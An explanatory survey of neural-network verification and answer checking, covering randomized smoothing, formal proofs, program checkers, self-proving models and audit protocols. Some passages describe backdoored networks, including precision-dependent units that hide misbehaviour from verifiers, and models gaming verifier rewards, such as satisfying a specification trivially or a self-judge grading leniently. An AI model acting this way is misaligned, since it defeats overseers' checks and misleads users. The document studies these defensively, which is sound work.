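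The set of inputs is as much of an obstacle to verification as the network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a sound verifier with only black-box access may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. A verifier with white-box access can reason about many inputs together, but it needs a compact description of the set, and no such description exists for "every way of asking for medical advice".

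One set of queries in the competition was designed to avoid this problem for a filter that detects, for example, when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to convert the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around them. They then asked whether a small network gives every point in the box the same label. The best tools settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it. The proofs also cover only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers.

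### Near a given point or over a whole region

Most of these queries only concern robustness near a given input. If the network labels a picture of a sloth as a race car, a robustness proof shows that it will give the same label to all very similar pictures. A network could be robust around all 10,000 images in a test set and still be wrong about the next picture, because the proved regions cover a tiny part of the space of possible images.

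Researchers designed the competition's best-known networks, ACAS Xu, to advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. There are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network receives five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as turning left. Ten properties specify what the networks should do over whole ranges of situations, such as when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Testers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 queries.

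The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes per query. They proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. The proofs cover every combination of the five numbers in the stated ranges, not just small neighbourhoods of recorded flights. But the ranges cover only some of the possible situations, and the properties do not specify the best instruction for each one, so a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice.

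Another set of queries covers an entire limited input space, for simple control systems with two to six variables, such as position and speed. The tester has to prove that every state the network marks as safe meets the safety limits, and that the system will never move from a safe state to an unsafe one. The leading tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. These queries come close to checking correctness over a whole input space, but the networks have at most a few thousand parameters, and their safety conditions are easy to write down.

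### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for networks of any size, because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the standard version in 2019. Instead of asking the network f about an input x once, they add random Gaussian noise to x many times, ask f about each noisy copy, and take the most common answer. Call the resulting classifier g. If the winning answer has a probability p of more than one half, then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

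R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

The formula works because moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. However complicated f is, the winner's share of the votes falls no faster than it would if f changed its answer along a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that worst case, moving the input a distance d towards the boundary reduces the share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

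For a large network nobody can calculate p exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. If 10,000 agree, the radius rises only to about 3.2σ. The certificate covers every input within the radius, including one that an adversary chose, but there is up to a 0.1% chance that it is wrong because the sample was misleading. It also applies only to g, so anyone using the model must run it on many noisy copies and take a vote for each answer.

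The radius measures the total change to the input, and it is small for images. With σ = 0.5, pixel values from 0 to 1, and 1,000 copies that all agree, R is about 1.2. If that change is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel image, each number can change by about 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Voting can also neutralize an undetected backdoor. In Goldwasser and colleagues' signature construction, noise almost always spoils the signature, so nearly all the noisy copies get the original model's answer. More generally, they showed that averaging works if the correct answers and the distribution of inputs change little over the distance the noise covers. When this condition holds, noisy copies of ordinary inputs are themselves fairly ordinary, so a model that is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs is wrong, on average, on about 1% of the copies.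 Wrong answers can then win the vote for at most about 2% of inputs.

Without that assumption, the vote does not remove their random-feature backdoor. Adding the secret change k to an input reverses the network's answer on the input and all its noisy copies, so it also reverses the vote, however wide the noise. The certificate stays valid, but its radius is always smaller than the length of k. If the correct answers and the distribution had been almost constant over that distance, the network would have been wrong about half the time, and the client would have rejected it. The assumption also excludes exact rules such as addition, because changing 68 + 58 to 68 + 57 changes the correct answer.

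### The network that actually runs

A proof about a network normally treats its numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0.

In the 64-bit format, the answer is 1. The order of operations matters too, because subtracting 2^24 from itself before adding 1 gives 1 in either format.

Szász and colleagues used this to build networks that behave differently on different computers. They added a few units to a classifier of handwritten digits, one of which does a sum like the one above. Depending on the result, the other units either keep the classifier's answers or change them. One network was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's answers depended on the order in which the computer added numbers. On the same graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11%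 when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten at once.

They then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them missed the network that depended on precision, and they also missed one that would misbehave only under a few unusual orders of addition. All of them caught an easier version. Some also caught one of medium difficulty, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck. The verifiers described the mathematical network correctly, but the program that ran computed a different function.

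An accuracy test on the computer that will run the network would expose a fall in accuracy to 0.11%. But the same units could activate any other behaviour. If they activated a backdoor that also needs a rare trigger in the input, the accuracy would hardly change. A proof can cover the running program if the precision, the rounding and the order of operations are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly. Many systems don't fix the order, because they divide the work among processors that finish at different times.

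The competition has a milder version of this problem. In 2026 the organizers began to check every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If an output violates the property only when they allow for an error of up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Using a fixed environment makes the results repeatable, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may come out differently in other software.

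### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

General-purpose verifiers don't use information about how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used such information to shorten proofs. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

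The networks work by giving the most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof can therefore put separate bounds on how strongly each number attracts attention, how well the network copies it, and how much everything else could interfere. This takes far fewer steps than trying every combination, and it gives a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs. The bound is still an average-case guarantee, since it doesn't identify which inputs fail, but unlike a bound from random tests, it can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

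Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and generally gave weaker bounds, while more faithful explanations gave tighter ones. The main obstacle was noise, in the form of many small effects in the weights with no apparent structure. These effects mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up. Later in 2024, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues) extended the approach to part of a network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face. The networks in both studies were tiny and did simple tasks, and somebody had to work out each mechanism first.

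### Proving programs instead of networks

If a rule can be written as a program, its structure often makes a proof much easier. Take a program that adds two whole numbers column by column from the right. In each column it adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the rest. The proof has two parts:

1. Each step is right. The digit written down, plus ten times the new carry, equals the two digits plus the old carry. With ten possibilities for each digit and two for the carry, there are only 200 cases to check.
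2. If the answer is right for the columns so far, a correct step makes it right for one more column.

Together, these parts prove that the program is correct for numbers of any length. A program that never carries, like Smith, would fail the first part as soon as two digits added up to ten. A neural network trained to add has no repeated step that a tester can read directly from it, so proofs about networks need bounds on thousands of separate units.

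Proofs about real programs are long and tedious, and language models have begun to write them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this is one of the best uses for them because it does no harm if they make things up. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one. The checker only guarantees that the proof supports the stated property, so people still have to make sure that this property is the one they want.

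Early results were mixed. In *ConVer* (May 2026), language models wrote contracts stating what each part of a program requires and guarantees. A conventional verification tool then used these contracts to try to prove properties of the whole program. On 11 test programs with recursion or loops, the best of three small or medium-sized models succeeded with seven. All three failed on the other four, where the properties depended on how several parts worked together.

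In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes applying the idea with a partner company, Theorem, to 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for them, and sometimes had to fix bugs in the code before a proof could succeed. For comparison, human experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

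The proofs cover only the libraries' security properties. They show that test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips, running one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. This is a worst-case guarantee within those limits, but a program that never has a memory error can still calculate the wrong answer.

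## Checking or correcting each answer

A proof that a program is correct has to cover every possible run in advance. Checking each answer when it arrives is often easier than certifying the program or model. The user then learns whether that answer is correct without having to know how the model behaves on other inputs.

### Program checkers

The computer scientist Manuel Blum proposed this approach in the 1980s, and Blum and Kannan developed it in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). A checker is a program that receives an input and another program's answer, and may ask that program further questions. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. For every program P, every input x and any number k that the user chooses, the checker must meet two conditions:

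1. If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
2. If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

With k = 20, the checker accepts a wrong answer at most about once in a million. If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may accept or reject the answer. A rejection therefore shows that P has a bug, but not that this answer is wrong. The checker must also be much faster than any program that solves the problem, because otherwise the user could run a correct program and compare the answers.

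Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 54 and 24 is 6, and also returns the numbers 1 and −2. The checker confirms two facts:

1. 6 divides both 54 and 24.
2. 6 = 1 × 54 − 2 × 24.

The first fact shows that 6 is a common divisor. The second shows that there is no larger one, because any number that divides both 54 and 24 also divides 54 − 2 × 24, which is 6. If the program had answered 3, no pair of whole numbers would have passed the second test, since adding or subtracting multiples of 54 and 24 always gives a multiple of 6. An answer of 12 could pass the second test, because 12 = 5 × 24 − 2 × 54, but it would fail the first because 12 does not divide 54.

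A 2026 paper titled *GCD* reports two subtle bugs in the Go programming language's code for this calculation, which is crucial for generating keys for the RSA cryptosystem. The two tests above would reject any wrong answer, whatever bug caused it, but they would not help if the code never finished.

Other checkers compare several of the program's answers with one another. Kompella and Adleman check programs that calculate powers modulo m (the remainder after dividing by m), using the rule

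a^b × a^c = a^(b + c).

If a program claims that 3^5 modulo 7 is 5, the checker can pick a random exponent, such as 4, and ask the program for 3^4 and 3^9 modulo 7. The correct answers are 4 and 6, which fit the claim because 5 × 4 = 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. A claim that 3^5 is 2 would fail, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1. This check works only if the program is right about most exponents, so the checker has to test that first.

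Kompella and Adleman point out that a checker tests the whole computation, including the hardware and the operating system. Rounding errors caused the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested to give wrong results. A checker would avoid this problem because it examines the answer the computer actually produced.

### Correcting a faulty linear program

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that for some functions a user can also recover the right answer from a program that gets it wrong. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarizes their work.

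Suppose a program P is meant to compute f(x) = 7x modulo 101. It is right about every input except 30, where the answer should be 8 but an adversary has changed it to 50. To find f(30), the user picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and calculates P(30 + r) − P(r), also modulo 101. If r is 45, this gives

P(75) − P(45) = 20 − 12 = 8.

The method fails only if r is 0 or 30, because only then does the user ask P about 30.

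In general, a linear function satisfies f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Since r is random, x + r is equally likely to be any input, regardless of how someone chose x. If P errs on 1% of inputs, each of the two answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. This holds for every x, including one chosen by an adversary on which P itself is always wrong. If the user makes three independent tries and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is at most

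3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

With 11 tries it falls to about one in 37 million.

The method turns an average-case guarantee about P into a worst-case guarantee about the corrected answers, apart from a small chance that r leads to a wrong answer. The adversary must not be able to predict r, and P must answer each question separately. If P received both questions together, it could subtract one from the other to find x and coordinate its answers.

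### Testing whether a program is nearly linear

The user also needs evidence that P is right about most inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's linearity test picks x and y at random and checks whether

P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y).

Each test needs only three calls to P, the fewest possible according to Moshkovitz (2016, *Lecture 16*). If P is linear, it always passes. If P differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of inputs, it fails a fraction of tests at least proportional to ε, so a long run of passes shows that P is close to some linear function.

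Choosing both x and y at random matters. Suppose P should return x modulo a large prime p, but adds 5 whenever x is in the upper half of the range. P is then wrong on about half of all inputs, but a tester who only checks that P(x + 1) = P(x) + 1 will almost never see a failure, because the relation breaks at just two values of x. The linearity test, with x and y both random, fails for about 62% of pairs.

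A program that computes 8x instead of 7x also passes the test, so the user still has to check that P is close to the right linear function. A linear function modulo p is determined by its value at 1, which the user can recover from P(1 + r) − P(r) and compare with 7. The user therefore needs only one known answer to complete the test.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Self-correction works even on inputs an adversary has chosen, so it can also help against backdoors. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to remove backdoors that nobody can detect.

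They introduce it with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n. To add x and y, the user picks a random u and has the program calculate

(x + u) + (y − u).

If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three steps are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over many tries is almost always right. The same method would also correct a machine that adds modulo 10,000 and has one sabotaged sum. When someone asks for that sum, the machine calculates it only if u is 0 or y, which happens in two cases out of 10,000.

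However, a saboteur who knew about this defence could corrupt every sum that starts with 68. Only one sum in 10,000 starts this way, but the first step in calculating 68 + 57 is always 68 + u, so every try would go wrong. The example avoids this by assuming the errors are scattered at random. In a defence against a deliberate backdoor, each question has to be equally likely to be any input, as x + r and r are for a linear function.

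Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such defences exist when the correct answers are close to one of three kinds of function. In the table, n is the number of input variables:

| Correct answers are close to | What the defence produces | New labelled examples | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no function with no small Fourier weights | A whole clean model | Some | Errors grow by at most a constant factor |
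| A linear function of real numbers | One answer at a time | None | Errors can grow about 20n times |
| A polynomial of degree d | One answer at a time | None | Errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d |

The first kind includes decision trees of limited depth and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". If every nonzero weight is large, changing a few answers cannot hide any of the parities with nonzero weights. The defender finds these parities by querying the suspect model, then estimates their weights from new examples that the attacker didn't control. The resulting model is essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

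For decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of n, this takes polynomial time, while the best known general method of learning them from random examples takes more than polynomial time. But the suspect model's error rate has to be very low, on the order of 1/n², which is around one error in a million with 1,000 inputs.

For linear functions of real numbers, adding a random r could take the input outside the range on which the model is accurate. The defender instead picks two random points on a line through the input, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region. She uses the line through the model's answers at those points to calculate the answer at the input, repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of questions she asks the model doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about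 n examples.

High-dimensional geometry reduces accuracy. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99% of the volume is more than 95% of the way from the centre to the surface. If the input is at the centre, both random points are likely to be far from it and close to each other, so a small error in either answer becomes a large one at the centre. To guarantee answers within 1 unit, the model must usually be within 1/2,000 of a unit. For a cubic polynomial with 100 inputs, that factor of 2,000 rises to roughly hundreds of millions.

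These defences query the model on inputs from across the whole input distribution, whereas randomized smoothing queries it only on inputs close to the original. To defeat them, an attacker would therefore have to damage the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can test. The defences assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region and that the correct answers have the stated structure. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs or the right replies to questions have such a structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

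### Models that prove their answers

If a task has a checker but no structure for self-correction, developers can train a model to supply what the checker needs. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call this a self-proving model. It gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier, a small program written by people, in an exchange of questions and replies known as an interactive proof. The verifier must have two properties:

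- Completeness: for every input, some prover can always convince it of the correct answer.
- Soundness: for every input, no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with a probability of more than s.

A model is β-self-proving if, on inputs from a stated distribution, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β. The guarantee of success is therefore average-case, but the protection against wrong answers is worst-case and applies to every input and every model, including one with a backdoor.

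Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training makes those the verifier accepts more likely. The second method doesn't need example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time before training starts.

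They tested the methods on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000, using a transformer with 6.3 million parameters. As in the example of 54 and 24, the proof consists of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the proof is 1 and −1, because 212 − 159 = 53. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so s is zero.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
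|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor. These steps helped most, and each training run with them took about 75 minutes, while the run with verifier feedback took more than a month. Models also proved answers for pairs of numbers that needed more steps than the training examples had shown, so they had not just learned to copy a fixed number of steps.

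Learning to give proofs slightly reduced the share of correct answers. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of answers, and about 97% of the rejected answers were correct but lacked a valid proof. Nobody needs a neural network to find a common divisor, because Euclid's algorithm is fast. The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but each new task needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own model.

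### Language models and proof checkers

In mathematics, one verifier covers many tasks. A proof assistant such as Lean uses a small program to check every step of a formal proof, so a model that writes its proofs in Lean is self-proving for any theorem it can state there. Amit and colleagues count earlier systems of this kind as special cases of their definition.

Training with automatic checks has since become the dominant way to train language models further after they have learned from text, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). But a model can learn to satisfy a check without doing what its designers wanted. For example, if the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper therefore audits the submitted program separately, and the audit can overrule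 the verifier.

A rising score in training is weaker evidence than an accepted proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model with about 200,000 calls to the verifier for Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs. The reward rose quickly, but it included partial credit for programs that compiled without passing verification. The paper concludes that the rise alone did not show that the model had improved at writing verified programs.

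Where no exact verifier exists, researchers often use a model as the judge, sometimes the same one that wrote the answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) warns that a model which scores its own answers can increase its reward by grading more leniently. It reduces this problem by also training the judge on labeled examples and penalizing it for approving answers that fail. Such a judge may be useful, but nobody has proved it sound, so its approval doesn't give a worst-case guarantee.

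### Proving that a model is close to the best available

Interactive proofs can also support claims about a whole model. Suppose a seller offers a bank a model that makes the right decision on 88% of loan applications. The bank can check that figure with a few hundred examples, but it may also want to know whether a much better model was possible. In 2021 Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, in which an untrusted seller has to convince the buyer that a model's error rate is close to the lowest in a stated class of models.

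Such a proof can be short for a simple class, such as the rules that approve every applicant whose income is at or above some cut-off. The seller points out two groups: applicants with incomes below $20,000 who would repay, and applicants with incomes of $20,000 or more who would default. If each group makes up 10% of all applicants, no cut-off can have an error rate below 10%, because a cut-off of $20,000 or more refuses everyone in the first group and a lower one approves everyone in the second. The bank only has to estimate the sizes of these two groups to know that a model with a 12% error rate is within two percentage points of the best cut-off.

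Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, apply interactive proofs to claims about average performance, such as accuracy or how often a model's outputs are harmless. In the simplest version, the auditor draws a large sample of inputs, the model's owner scores all the outputs, and the auditor rescores a few at random. For the auditor to detect a claim that is off by one percentage point, the owner has to score tens of thousands of outputs, but the auditor only has to rescore a few hundred. To shift the average by one point, the owner has to misreport at least 1% of the scores, and 300 random checks would miss all of these only about 5% of the time.

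The two sides may honestly disagree about some scores. Couteau and colleagues can allow for this only if the average disagreement is less than half the error they want to detect. Beger and colleagues' graders disagreed about 15% of outputs on average. At that rate, an audit can detect only claims that are off by more than 30 points. All these results are average-case guarantees.

### When the checker rejects an answer

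Amit and colleagues suggest asking the model again or finding a better one. The user could also run a slower, trusted program or pass the question to a person. Asking again works well if the model's failures are random, but it gives a wrong answer more chances to be accepted. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of false proofs, a model that makes 100 independent attempts with false proofs has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. The user therefore needs a verifier with a much lower error rate per attempt.

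A checker can block a wrong answer but can't guarantee a right one. An attacker with a backdoor could make the model fail to prove anything whenever the trigger appears, so checking, like dynamic detection, needs a safe fallback. Self-correction doesn't need one because it always returns an answer.

### Tasks without a cheap check

Checking needs a precise specification and a way to confirm an answer with much less work than finding it. Many tasks, such as writing a good summary, have no precise specification. Others have one, but no known short proof that an answer meets it. For example, it is easy to measure the length of a delivery route through 1,000 towns, but there is no known general way to prove quickly that the route is the shortest. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but the prover may need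 an impractical amount of time.

Self-correction is rarer still because it requires a formula for computing the answer for one input from the answers for other, random inputs. Linear functions and polynomials have such formulas, but there is no known way to compute a photograph's label from the labels of other random photographs.

When correctness depends on human judgement, a verifier should ideally consult people only a few times. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this is impossible in general, because the result may depend on every judgement. They show that a single untrusted model can prove its result if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share ε of the judgements change. The verifier then needs to check only about 1/ε judgements.

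This suits a verdict that depends on what most reviewers think, if the majority is large. It is less suitable for one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. If the contract has 1,000 passages, changing one judgement can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. But if ten people judge each passage, changing about five of the 10,000 judgements can still change the verdict. That is one in 2,000, so the verifier would have to check about 2,000 judgements, more than if one person had read all 1,000 passages.
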